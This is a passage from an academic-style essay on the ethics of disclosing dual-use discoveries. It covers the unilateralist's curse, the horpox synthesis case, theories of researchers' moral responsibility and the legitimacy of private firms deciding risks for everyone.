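Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents who ignored their contemporaries. In the 2013 version, they admit that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing. The 2016 version omits Galileo but keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues who could have leaked the study presumably thought it would be wrong.

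Acting alone may look better in hindsight than it is, because people remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did damage. Humanity may also have been lucky, like a gambler who wins a foolish bet. Or scholars may once have deferred to authority so much that the unilateralist's curse pushed them closer to the right amount of defiance. Ellsberg might have won a vote on leaking the Pentagon Papers if the American public had been included.

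The argument about deference seems to me the most persuasive of these replies, but it supports the principle only if scientists are no longer too timid. Bostrom and colleagues think this is plausible because science now rewards originality. Lewis and colleagues lend some support by observing that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers chose not to publish. The reply about Ellsberg is less satisfactory, because the principle will permit almost anything if a holder may choose the electorate after deciding what to do.

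The 2013 version also raises a worry about power with the example of a group of mafia bosses, who would do less harm if each were ready to leave the cartel whenever he thought best. Similarly, a few firms that held the same embarrassing discovery could appeal to conformity to keep one another quiet.

An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold most people back, and that a general principle of conformity would hold them back further. On this view, anyone who opposes an action should point to a specific harm.

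This may well be right for most human activity. But the essay accepts the need for caution in exceptional matters such as sharing weapons technology, and many dual-use disclosures are among them. It adds that the dangers in such cases are widely understood and that altruists who act alone are at most a minor factor. This is much less convincing, given how late Ekins began to think about misuse.

A reader's comment under the essay makes the better point that Galileo and Ellsberg are poor tests of the theory. The model assumes that the parties share an aim and differ only in their estimates, which was not true of Galileo and the Church. The two examples therefore don't count against the principle, but the principle also covers fewer cases. A company and a government may disagree about what counts as a good outcome, and averaging their estimates won't settle that.

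### Do sensible people already correct for it?

The model describes labs that act on their first impression, but a rational lab would not. Suppose a disclosure is as likely to be good as bad, and each of five labs has evidence that points the right way three times out of four. A lab with favourable evidence should notice that its choice matters only if the other four keep quiet. If they do so because their own evidence is unfavourable, the chance that the disclosure is good is only 1 in 28, so the lab should keep quiet too.

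The reasoning undermines itself if every lab follows it. All five then stay silent whatever their evidence, so no lab can learn anything from the others' silence, and each has reason to trust its own evidence again. The 2013 version describes a way to avoid this, in which each lab acts on favourable evidence only some of the time, and less often the more labs there are.

The objection shows that the curse is not inevitable. That is consistent with Bostrom and colleagues, who present this kind of correction as one way to follow their principle. But they doubt that real people can make it. A holder would need to estimate how many other holders there are and how reliable their evidence is, and to express benefits and harms as a single number. Practice might help bidders at auctions, who can see when they have overpaid and bid lower next time. But a small firm may face only one decision about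 a dual-use disclosure, and may never learn whether it chose well.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016), also at Oxford, accepts the theory but asks where it matters in practice. He gives the example of a researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. She should pass it on, because later stages of drug testing exist to catch such problems. Markets and courts also make good use of individual errors, and international negotiations make it unlikely that one city will start cooling the planet on its own.

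Armstrong thinks the curse is dangerous where no such safeguard exists, as with small risks of enormous harm, badly regulated fields and new technologies. His argument suggests a useful test, whether anyone could still catch the mistake after the holder has acted. Someone could with the malaria drug, but mostly not with a published recipe or a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so his response offers very little reassurance about dual-use disclosure.

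### What a small firm lacks

Armstrong also says that smaller companies need to worry less than companies like Google, because a government can more easily use regulation to take their products off the market later. That is reasonable for products but not for disclosures, since a published paper is equally hard to recall whether the company has twelve employees or a hundred thousand. A small firm also has handicaps of its own.

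A firm rarely knows who might misuse its discovery. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same information can be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state but harmless in the hands of a terrorist who lacks the equipment to use it. Intelligence services may know which groups are recruiting chemists or buying equipment, but they have little reason to tell a start-up. Without that information, the firm's estimate of what disclosure would do is less accurate. In the earlier example, increasing the standard deviation of a lab's error from 1 to 2 raises the chance that it makes the harmful disclosure from 16 to 31 per cent.

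The firm may also want publicity. A little-known company can gain clients, investors and invitations from a striking paper, though it can also gain critics. Suppose the attention is worth 0.5 to the firm, and the firm counts this in its decision, perhaps without noticing. It will then disclose whenever its honest estimate is above −0.5, and the chance of a harmful disclosure again rises to 31 per cent. With both handicaps, the chance is 40 per cent. The values of 2 and 0.5 are only illustrative, and the effect of publicity is, strictly speaking, self-interest, which the curse does not require.

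Finally, a small firm often has no review board, as in Ekins's case. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that scientific incentives make this worse by discouraging researchers from seeking advice early. Yet if the firm averaged its estimate with those of just two equally good advisers whose errors were independent of its own, the chance of a harmful disclosure would fall from 16 to 4 per cent. Colleagues who own shares in the company would help less, because they would probably err in the same direction as the firm.

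### The horsepox test

In March 2017 Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, announced that it was developing a new smallpox vaccine. It had paid scientists at the University of Alberta to recreate horsepox, a related virus that researchers considered extinct. A vaccination campaign wiped out smallpox by 1980, and according to KPBS (2018) the virus should now exist only in secure laboratories in the United States and Russia. The techniques for recreating horsepox would also apply to smallpox, as David Evans, who led the work, had told the World Health Organization. The open-access journal *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018.

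A month later, Gregory Lewis asked in *Horsepox synthesis* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2018) whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagined one scientist out of 100 deciding to pursue research that should be left alone, with consequences that could in theory be unconscionable. If each of 100 scientists has only a 1 per cent chance of misjudging such a project, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 63 per cent.

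Experts disagreed about the horsepox work, as one would expect from the model. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, wrote that publication made it easier to recreate smallpox and that the benefits did not justify the risks. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, thought the work would remain technically difficult after publication, which limited misuse by some kinds of attacker. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, saw no major change in the likelihood that smallpox would return, though he had been the horsepox paper's academic editor, as Coyne (2018) notes in *Horsepox*. The people who thought well of the project carried it out without needing the critics' agreement.

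This fits the curse but does not prove that it was at work. If Thiel was right, the disclosure may have been worth making. There is also no evidence that other laboratories had considered the project and declined it, and few may have been able to do it. Noyce and Evans (2018) say in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that it took advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have.

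Noyce and Evans also deny that they acted without supervision. They had informed the World Health Organization of their research interests, obtained their institution's approvals and commissioned a legal review. Four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. They consulted considerably more than Ekins did before his experiment. But the virus already existed by the time the agencies had a paper to read, and Noyce and Evans do not say whether any of the four could have stopped publication.

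The motives were also mixed. A case study in Pandora Report (2024) lists three reasons the researchers gave: to show that the synthesis was possible, to develop a virus that attacks cancer cells, and to make a candidate smallpox vaccine. Tonix used the vaccine to justify the project, but Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found that case weak. Newer vaccines already avoided the heart problems Tonix hoped to prevent, and the American government, the only customer large enough to justify the cost, had said it did not want to develop another. Tonix had told potential investors it might sell the vaccine, or sell a government voucher, awarded for certain new medicines, that speeds up review of a different drug. It noted that such vouchers had sold for as much as $125 million.

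If Koblentz is right, Tonix may have suffered from something closer to the winner's curse. Larger companies were leaving biodefence, a sign that Tonix might be overestimating the market. A commercial mistake like this normally hurts only the shareholders, but this one also helped bring about a publication whose risks fell on everyone.

Koblentz argues that an independent group of experts from several disciplines should have weighed the benefits and risks before the work began. Neither American nor Canadian rules on dual-use research required this. The American rules applied only to institutions that received federal money for life-science research, and Tonix received none. Because the project was privately funded, it also did not go through the scientific review that federal agencies give proposals, which might have tested the claims about the vaccine.

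In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox and the basis of existing vaccines. Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that this time no one seemed to take note.

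## How much responsibility can one person or firm bear?

No one is known to have used the horsepox paper to recreate smallpox. If someone did, he would be a mass murderer, but it is harder to say how much blame Evans, Tonix or the journal would also bear. Similarly, Ekins refused to hand over his list because he did not want to be responsible for what other people might make from it.

Responsibility can mean a duty to take care before a decision, or liability to blame after it. The philosopher John Forge connects the two in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), arguing that people deserve blame for an oversight only if they already had a duty to look. If a railway guard forgets to close a carriage door and a passenger falls out, the guard is to blame because checking the doors was his job, but a bystander who failed to notice the open door is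 not. A guard who checks every door has done his duty, even if a passenger later forces one open.

### The argument for responsibility

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (Douglas, 2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas (not the Thomas Douglas of the influenza example) asks what scientists owe to the people their work might harm. She borrows two definitions from Joel Feinberg: a person is reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one unknowingly but should have known. A farmer who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer, and whose fire spreads, was negligent if he didn't think about how to control it and reckless if he saw the danger and lit it anyway.

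Together, her work and Forge's support an argument that researchers are responsible for foreseeable misuse:

1. Everyone has a duty not to create unreasonable risks for others, either knowingly or through carelessness.
2. Someone who makes or discloses a discovery can create such a risk, even if another person would do the harm.
3. Scientists are not exempt from this duty.
4. The researcher foresaw the misuse, or a reasonable colleague in her place would have.
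5. She could have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost.
6. She therefore had a duty to reduce it, and if she did not, she deserves some of the blame.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Heather Douglas mostly defends the third, which many scientists once rejected. In 1947, for example, the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that scientists needed complete freedom to pursue knowledge. Douglas replies that nobody values knowledge above everything else, since no parent would hand over a child for chemical experiments. Some jobs do release people from ordinary duties. A defence lawyer may keep quiet about a client's past crimes, but only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Nobody has the job of thinking through the consequences of each scientist's work.

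Often only the people doing the research can foresee an accident. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, for example, the physicist Hans Bethe checked whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and found that it could not. The example is less helpful for misuse, because Bethe was an expert on nuclear reactions, but a chemist has no special knowledge of the terrorists who might misuse a discovery.

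Forge defends the second premise by rejecting the view that people are responsible only for what they intend. Suppose a scientist studies how to reprocess nuclear fuel to dispose of waste, and knows that the same work can yield material for bombs. Forge holds that she must justify the project as if its main purpose were to make bombs, and then offer safe waste disposal as a reason not to abandon it. Only benefits that prevent harm count in her favour. This standard is so strict that a quicker way to design perfumes could not justify even a slight risk of misuse. Heather Douglas, by contrast, would let the scientist weigh new knowledge as a good in itself.

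The fifth premise depends on what researchers can reasonably do. In *Taking due care* (2008), Frida Kuhlau and colleagues proposed five criteria for preventable harm and used them to assess obligations others had suggested for life scientists. They concluded that preventing or responding to bioterrorism is beyond scientists' responsibility, and that it is more reasonable to ask scientists to consider the possible harms of their own research, protect access to sensitive material and knowledge, and report activities of concern.

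Kuhlau and colleagues describe the responsibility as preventing harm that is foreseeable and highly probable. Requiring the harm to be foreseeable seems right, but requiring it to be highly probable would be too strict. Thomas Douglas's hypothetical influenza project was unlikely to lead to an attack, yet the risk outweighed the vaccine's expected benefit. A scientist who ignored that risk because an attack was unlikely would be reckless.

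### Harm that someone else chooses to do

People do not usually blame a shop that sells a kitchen knife to a murderer. One might similarly say that a scientist is not responsible for harm that an attacker freely chooses to cause with the scientist's discovery.

In *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, Ehni (2008) imagines a scientist who publishes a detailed way to make bacteria more dangerous. A few months later, someone uses it in an attack that the scientist did not plan or encourage. Ehni compares the scientist to someone who leaves a pile of stones lying about and mentions that they could go through windows. That is harmless in most places, but careless if people nearby are looking for stones to throw and he should have known it. Ehni concludes that the scientist bears a low degree of blame, but that even a low degree of responsibility for deaths can be the basis of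 strict duties.

Seumas Miller, another philosopher in Rappert and Selgelid's book, proposes a principle against foreseeably giving people the means to do great harm when they would do it given the chance. Other considerations can override it, as when a government arms its police. He also accepts that an intervening attacker may reduce a scientist's responsibility, though not necessarily to nothing. The law sometimes takes a similar view. UBC Wiki describes a lawyer whose behaviour exposed people to fraud and who remained liable even though a third party committed the wrong.

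An attacker's free choice to misuse a discovery reduces the blame on whoever disclosed it more than it reduces their duty to take care. A locksmith shouldn't leave his master keys in the street, even though he would be less to blame than a burglar who used them.

Another common defence is that somebody else would have made the discovery anyway. According to Ehni, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that science would eventually produce any truth, however undesirable, and that bans on research were too easy to evade. If so, one scientist's restraint seems pointless.

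Miller gives an example that counts against this defence. Five men each stab a sixth man once, and he dies, although no single wound was either necessary or sufficient to kill him. If "he would have died anyway" were an excuse, all five could use it and nobody would be to blame for the death. In the same way, if ten laboratories could each publish a dangerous method, each could claim that one of the others would have published it anyway.

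The comparison has limits, because the five men were trying to kill. Their case shows that making no difference to the outcome doesn't by itself excuse a wrong, but it doesn't settle whether publication was wrong. That can depend on how likely rediscovery is, as Thomas Douglas's arithmetic showed, and on when it would happen. Suppose another group will certainly find the method in three years, and hospitals need two years to prepare a defence. Publishing today would give attackers two years to use the method before the defence was ready, whereas a private warning today would let hospitals finish preparing a year before the rediscovery. In this case, the certainty of rediscovery makes the warning urgent but doesn't justify publishing the method.

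A firm may also have a motive for believing that someone else will do it. Miller points out that companies are likely to give too much weight to their commercial interests when they think a less scrupulous competitor will go ahead. An executive who argues that a competitor will go ahead should be able to name it, or at least say why there is likely to be one.

### What a scientist should foresee

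Ekins and his co-authors wrote of misuse, "We are not trained to consider it." It would be harsh to blame people for missing a danger nobody had taught them to look for.

The usual legal test of negligence is what a reasonable person would have noticed. Heather Douglas thinks this test is easier to apply to scientists than to the general public, because scientists belong to close communities that constantly discuss the implications of their work. Forge adds that applicants for research money already predict the benefits of their projects and could predict the harms too. He doesn't expect scientists to foresee everything, since Newton could not have known every use of his theory of gravitation. But some dangers are visible early. Leo Szilard, for example, saw the danger of publishing nuclear data and urged Frédéric Joliot-Curie not to do it.

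Scientific bodies have also told researchers to consider how their work might be misused. In 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, a network of national science academies, issued a statement that the academies of more than 60 countries endorsed. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, the panel asked scientists always to consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work, and said that a good conscience did not justify ignoring misuse. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* examined eight codes of conduct and found rules such as reporting risks and routinely assessing one's own projects. But all eight codes were about biological research, and a programmer who designs drugs may never have read one.

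If von Csefalvay is right that computational chemists already knew of the danger, a reasonable colleague would have foreseen the misuse, and Ekins's excuse is poor. But if Ekins and Urbina were typical, the test excuses a whole profession because its members are equally unaware. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology blames the system more than the people in it. American rules concentrated on known pathogens, so new dangers were most likely to appear where security experts paid least attention, and most researchers had no incentive to look. The essay cites iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology, as evidence that training is practical, since it teaches about 6,000 students a year to consider the social context of their projects.

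A lack of training can reasonably reduce a scientist's blame and shift some of it to those who should have provided the training. But that excuse no longer holds once somebody has raised the question of misuse. Spiez Laboratory's invitation raised it before the experiment, and Ekins still went ahead without assessing the risks. By Feinberg's definitions, that is closer to negligence than to recklessness, but only if the risk was large enough to be unreasonable, which the critics of the experiment would deny.

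### Too much for one person?

Even a well-trained scientist could not become an expert on terrorism, public health and national security in her spare time. Ehni thinks the responsibility can be far too great for a single scientist or editor. He proposes four duties: to stop some kinds of research, to search systematically for dual-use dangers, to inform the authorities, and to keep some results secret. He calls them imperfect duties, Immanuel Kant's term for obligations that are real but depend on circumstances. The duties can conflict, since a scientist who stops her research cannot use it to find countermeasures.

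Heather Douglas warns that scientists cannot hand over all responsibility for considering the consequences of their work without giving up their independence. They make important choices throughout a project, so anyone who took over that responsibility would have to follow the work at every stage and have the power to change it. She accepts partial sharing, such as with the boards that review experiments on human subjects.

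Outside review seems less burdensome for disclosure than for research in general, because an outsider can review a talk, a paper or a request for data without watching every experiment. But this review would have come too late to stop Urbina's overnight run, so he and Ekins would still have needed to think ahead themselves.

In her doctoral thesis, Kuhlau proposed an "ethic of deliberation". According to Uppsala University's *Scientists have a responsibility for research that can be used to harm* (2013), this means setting up structures in which everyone with a stake can communicate and share responsibility. The summary by the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics says individual scientists should still always consider possible harms, report activities of concern and be prepared to limit the spread of some results. Kuhlau and colleagues have also proposed a precautionary principle, quoted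 in *Gain-of-Function Research*, that obliges "the scientific community" to take precautions when there is serious and credible concern about misuse. This relieves the lone researcher, but some particular member of the community still has to act.

Miller's theory of collective responsibility tries to explain how a group can share a duty without its members losing theirs. He starts from joint action, in which several people each do their part towards a shared end and rely on the others to do theirs. They are jointly responsible for any morally significant outcome of that action that they could foresee. Each may carry full responsibility, like the five men with knives, or only a small part, like one of the many scientists who mapped the human genome. They may carry none for an outcome that was improbable, far in the future and dependent on many other people's choices.

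In a large organisation, the joint actions of several groups can combine into a larger joint action. Miller describes an army in which a mortar squad, a group of pilots and a platoon of infantry each act jointly, and together win a battle. In a drug company, one team might train a model, another run it and a third write the paper, so that the company makes a disclosure that no team made by itself. In *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Miller, 2018), he says that scientists and others have a moral responsibility to cooperate in reducing the risks, even where they have no legal one. On this account, a chemist who only supplied the data still shares that responsibility.

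When several teams share responsibility, each may assume that another has thought about misuse. Suppose four people read a draft paper, and each has only a 10 per cent chance of raising the matter because she expects the others to. If their choices are independent, the chance that all four stay silent is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. With a single named reviewer who does the job properly nine times out of ten, it would be 10 per cent. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) reports that scholars agree every stakeholder has ethical responsibilities. This is probably true, but it leaves open which of the four readers should raise the matter.

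Miller's idea of institutional responsibility offers a remedy. A laboratory assistant whose job includes cleaning the test tubes is responsible for cleaning them even if he never does. A firm can likewise make one person responsible for asking about misuse and give that person enough time and authority to do it. Everyone else still has a duty to tell that person what they know, and nobody can later claim to have thought it was someone else's job.

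### The employee, the chief executive and the firm

The employee who runs the work usually sees the results first. *Startup Ethics*, which examines the conduct of scientists and engineers at the blood-testing company Theranos, argues that such people have a duty to avoid causing harm, to try to prevent certain harms and to alert those at risk. For Urbina, this might have meant asking, before he started the program, what would happen to the file. Acting on a superior's suggestion reduces an employee's blame but does not remove it, particularly if he understands the software better than the superior does.

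A chief executive can stop a project, pay for outside advice or postpone a paper. *Taking action on developmental toxicity*, an article about scientists' duties to protect children from harmful chemicals, argues that a greater ability to prevent harm brings a greater responsibility to do so. By that standard Ekins had more responsibility than Urbina, even leaving aside that the experiment was his idea. An executive also has to find out what his staff are doing, and he is at fault for not knowing about a worrying result if he never set up a way for them to report it.

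The firm has duties that outlast both of them. If Urbina took another job, someone would still have to guard the encrypted list and know why. The firm should keep a record of who has access, adopt a written procedure for new discoveries and set aside money for advice. It can also compensate victims on a scale that no employee could. But Miller assigns collective responsibility to the people who act together, so blaming the firm does not clear its members. In a company of a dozen people, there may be little difference between the firm and its members anyway, because a procedure that the owner can waive whenever he likes does little to protect against his own mistakes.

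If a firm decides to release a program that its own chemist thinks is dangerous, she can object in writing, ask for an outside opinion and refuse to prepare the release. If the firm ignores her, she can report it to a regulator or a security agency, which Kuhlau and colleagues consider a reasonable obligation. She may lose her job and achieve nothing. In many countries the law mainly protects employees who report illegal conduct, and a reckless disclosure may be legal, just as the American rules on dual-use research did not cover Tonix. It would be much easier to blame the chief executive for ignoring her written objection than to blame her for going no further.

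An employee might find that her firm is withholding a warning. She can tell the authorities or the people at risk that the danger exists without giving them the method. Leaking everything would recreate the unilateralist's curse inside the firm, because the employee most willing to disclose would decide for everyone.

### One who published and one who kept silent

An invented case shows how a researcher's duty to take care can differ from her blame for what follows. Nadia's AI system finds a flaw in a common insulin pump that would let a stranger change the dose. She consults the manufacturer, the regulator and a security expert, and takes their advice to wait for a repair and leave out the details. Almost every clinic then installs the repair. A year after she publishes, a criminal works out the missing details from her paper and kills a patient whose clinic had ignored the repair notice.

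Piet finds a similar flaw in another make of pump. He is afraid of giving somebody the idea, so he locks away his files and tells no one. Ten months later a gang discovers the flaw independently and injures 40 patients. The patients' clinics would have switched pumps if anyone had warned them.

Piet deserves more blame than Nadia, even though her paper helped to cause a death and his silence gave the gang no information. Nadia looked for the danger, consulted people who knew more than she did and followed sensible advice, so the blame for the death belongs to the criminal and in part to the clinic. Piet knew which patients were in danger and could have protected them by calling the manufacturer.

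Piet's case is difficult for Forge's theory. Following the philosopher Bernard Gert, Forge holds that moral rules forbid people to cause harm, while preventing harm is an ideal they are encouraged but not required to pursue. His reason is that a person can avoid harming anyone but cannot help everyone. This is sensible about charity in general, but much less convincing about someone who may be the only person to know of a danger and could remove it in ten minutes.

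*The Idea of Precaution* takes a stricter view. Because researchers are often the first or only people able to recognise the damage their work could do, it requires them to alert the authorities and the public early, and the state to react quickly. Therapists have a related legal duty. In the Tarasoff case of 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, perhaps by warning them. Later courts disagreed about whether the duty requires an identifiable victim or only a foreseeable danger. That question bears on Piet's case, because he knew which pump the 40 patients wore but could not have named them.

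Piet's and Nadia's responsibility should not depend on luck. Piet would have been just as careless if the gang had never found the flaw. Britain's Nursing and Midwifery Council says in *Causation*, its fitness-to-practise guidance, that it concentrates on the misconduct rather than the consequences. Its purpose is to protect the public, whereas a court awarding damages has to ask what harm followed. The regulator's approach suits dual-use disclosure better, because most careless disclosures will never lead to an attack that anyone can trace. Consulting others would not have cleared Nadia if she had asked only friends who wanted their names on the paper.

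### A duty to consult or a right to decide?

It seems unfair to blame people for decisions they could not control, so someone who has to answer for a disclosure might claim the right to decide whether to make it. Heather Douglas thinks scientists will keep their independence only if they meet their responsibilities, but this does not give a careful scientist authority over everyone else. She compares scientists to car drivers, who must also take due care. That duty allows a driver to refuse to drive a car with bad brakes, but it doesn't entitle him to set the speed limit.

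By the same reasoning, Ekins's wish not to be responsible gave him a good reason to refuse to take part in something he thought dangerous, but not a right to decide what the government or the public should know. The difference matters most when refusing can itself hurt people, as in the case of Piet, who could have defended his silence in Ekins's words.

The duty of care implies that a researcher must consult others whenever her decision depends on facts that she lacks and they could supply. She has to ask early enough for the answer to affect her decision, and to ask people who might say no. In an emergency she may have to act before consulting anyone, as Piet should have done if he had learned of the gang's plan the night before. If she has time to consult and rejects the advice, she must give a reason, and she bears more of the blame if the advisers were right.

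If Nadia tells the regulator everything she knows and it forbids her to warn anyone, the regulator bears most of the blame for any resulting harm to patients.

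## What would give anyone the right to decide for everyone?

A regulator that forbids Nadia to warn patients may have the legal power to do so without having the right. A journal can likewise have the power to publish a paper without having the right. In 2005 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, considered a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed at least 50 million people. The board unanimously supported publication. Donald Kennedy, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, treat his remark as a warning about leaving such decisions to scientists and publishers. Kennedy did have the power to publish, since the board could only advise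 him, but he still needed a reason why the choice should be his.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it has that right. A well-liked company could be legitimate only in the sociological sense.

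On their account, the right to rule has two parts. The people who run the institution must be morally justified in making rules and getting others to comply. The others must also have a reason to comply that doesn't depend on agreeing with each rule, which philosophers call a content-independent reason. A man who has agreed to his club's rules has such a reason to wear a tie at dinner, even if he thinks ties are silly.

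A firm that publishes a dangerous method decides what risk everyone else will live with, and they cannot reverse that decision. If the firm also expects them to accept the decision because the discovery was its own, it is claiming authority, even though it gives nobody an order.

### Where the right might come from

The company that paid for the computers and staff usually owns the results. John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people come to own what they have worked on, provided they leave enough, and as good, for others. Ownership explains fairly well why Ekins could refuse to send his file to other scientists. It is a much weaker justification for disclosure, because owning something doesn't include a right to endanger people with it. A farmer may keep or sell his bull, for example, but may not let it loose in a crowded street.

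Freedom of expression seems a better ground for disclosure. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), defended open discussion because people who silence an opinion lose the chance to correct their errors. But he also thought that what people may say depends on the circumstances. A newspaper should be free to claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but a man who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment.

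Defenders of scientific freedom add that knowledge is valuable in itself and that open research improves health. Evans and colleagues accept both points but deny that they give scientists complete discretion, because that would require the benefits of openness to outweigh the harm every time. They imagine a laboratory that finds an easy way to make a germ as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. Hardly anyone would say that being scientists entitles its staff to publish the method. Freedom of inquiry still creates a presumption against interference, partly because researchers who cannot predict what a censor will forbid tend to drop even harmless projects.

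A chemist may understand her molecule better than any minister does, but she is an expert on only part of the question. Evans and colleagues point out that judging the risk can take knowledge of national security, some of it classified, and that scientists advance their careers by publishing. Even complete expertise would not give her the right to decide for everyone, just as a dentist's knowledge of what a patient should eat does not entitle the dentist to control the patient's diet. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), calls the step from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy".

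On Joseph Raz's account, knowledge can help justify authority without giving every expert the right to give orders. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an authority normally has its standing because people follow the reasons they already have better by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. Hospital managers, for example, already have reason to protect their patients. If they would protect patients better by following a board's instructions about which antidotes to stock than by relying on their own guesses, the board has authority over them on that subject.

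On this view, authority varies with the person and the topic. Raz says an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. By the same reasoning, a government might have authority over Ekins about who was trying to obtain nerve agents, but not about how to predict toxicity. However, Raz's theory is about instructions. It can support a body that tells laboratories what to publish, but it offers little support for a laboratory that simply publishes, because the strangers the laboratory puts at risk have received no instruction to follow.

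Thomas Christiano, quoted in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), holds that citizens must obey democratic decisions because a democratic assembly made them, not because of their content. The losing side has had an equal say and so has a reason to accept the result. A majority that denied a minority its vote could not appeal to that reason. It also applies only to voters. Buchanan and Keohane observe that democratic governments answer to their own people and may disregard foreigners whom their decisions seriously affect.

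Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), asks who should get a vote. Voters cannot settle this by voting, because somebody must first decide who can vote. A natural answer is to include everyone whose interests the decision affects. Because who is affected depends on what the voters choose, Goodin concludes that the vote should go to everyone whom any possible choice might affect, which means giving nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything.

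Giving everyone in the world a vote sounds absurd for most decisions, such as where a village puts its bus shelter. It is much less absurd for a decision about disclosing a method of making a new pandemic virus, which could affect anyone alive. Goodin knew that a worldwide electorate was impractical, and considered limiting what a smaller electorate may do to outsiders, or making it compensate them. Neither alternative helps much with the virus, because nobody could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and someone would still need the authority to limit what the smaller electorate may do.

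### The argument against private decisions

These grounds can be combined into an argument that private holders should not decide alone:

1. Disclosing a dangerous discovery imposes a serious risk on people all over the world.
2. Nobody may impose such a risk on people without a justification that they could reasonably accept.
3. A private holder has no mandate from these people and does not answer to them.
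4. Therefore a private holder may not decide alone.

The first premise is true of only some discoveries. Details of a contagious virus could endanger everyone, whereas the flaw in Nadia's insulin pump endangers the people who wear that pump. If the critics of Ekins's experiment are right, his list endangered hardly anybody. At first, only the holder can judge whether the argument applies to her discovery. Even if she accepts that she must not decide alone about some discoveries, she has to judge alone whether hers is one of them.

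Thomas Douglas's example of an influenza project illustrates what the second premise requires. The scientist in it risks other people's lives on a project expected to kill 5,000 people and save 2,500. If both effects were spread evenly over 8 billion people, each person would face a 1 in 1.6 million chance of being killed in return for a 1 in 3.2 million chance of being saved, a trade anyone could reasonably refuse.

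Suppose the vaccine would save 20,000 people, not 5,000, raising each person's chance of being saved to 1 in 800,000. Everyone then gains on average and could accept the gamble. But if only rich countries can afford the vaccine, a farmer in Malawi bears the risk and gets nothing. He has a complaint that the rich do not, even though the expected total of lives is unchanged, so a favourable total does not by itself satisfy the second premise.

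The premise depends on what people could reasonably accept because eight billion people cannot all be consulted, and if everyone's actual consent were required, one eccentric could block a vaccine. Evans and colleagues borrow a similar test from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's 1972 essay on free speech. Scanlon compared a ban on instructions for making bombs at home with a ban on calling for revolution. Both bans might prevent violence, but people could accept only the first without giving up their freedom to decide what to believe.

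Scanlon later revised the basis of his theory, but the contrast helps separate real dangers from those that are merely convenient to claim. Evans and colleagues think that reasonable people of any political view can recognise the danger of a recipe for a pandemic. They contrast this with an attempt by US Environmental Protection Agency officials in 2003 to suppress data on climate change. Scanlon's test was meant for governments that restrict speech, but the farmer in Malawi can fairly put the same question to a laboratory that wants to publish.

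A laboratory might have an excellent justification for what it decides, but the argument's conclusion is about who decides. The argument therefore still needs the premise that people could reasonably object to the decider even when the decision is good. This is sometimes true. If a man secretly moves his neighbour's savings into another fund and doubles them, she may still be angry that he did it without asking. But if he pulls her out of the path of a bus, she is unlikely to object that he lacked permission.

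The argument is strong when there is time to ask somebody suitable about a disclosure, but it has almost no force when a hospital needs a warning tonight.

A firm might dispute the third premise on the grounds that it answers to its owners, its customers and the courts. Buchanan and Keohane say accountability consists of standards to meet, information about whether the institution meets them, and somebody able to penalize it if it does not. They add that an institution can be highly accountable to the wrong people. Their example is the World Bank, which has traditionally answered to its biggest donors. A drug company may likewise answer scrupulously to its shareholders, while the farmer in Malawi never learns that it made a decision.

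The firm's better reply is that elected lawmakers could have forbidden it to publish and chose not to. Free countries generally let people do what the law doesn't prohibit, and few would want scientists to seek permission for every paper. But a gap in the law shows approval only if lawmakers have thought about the matter. The American rules didn't cover Tonix, for example, but it would be odd to read that gap as a decision to trust privately funded firms. And one country's legislature can't give permission on behalf of another's citizens.

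### Does the argument prove too much?

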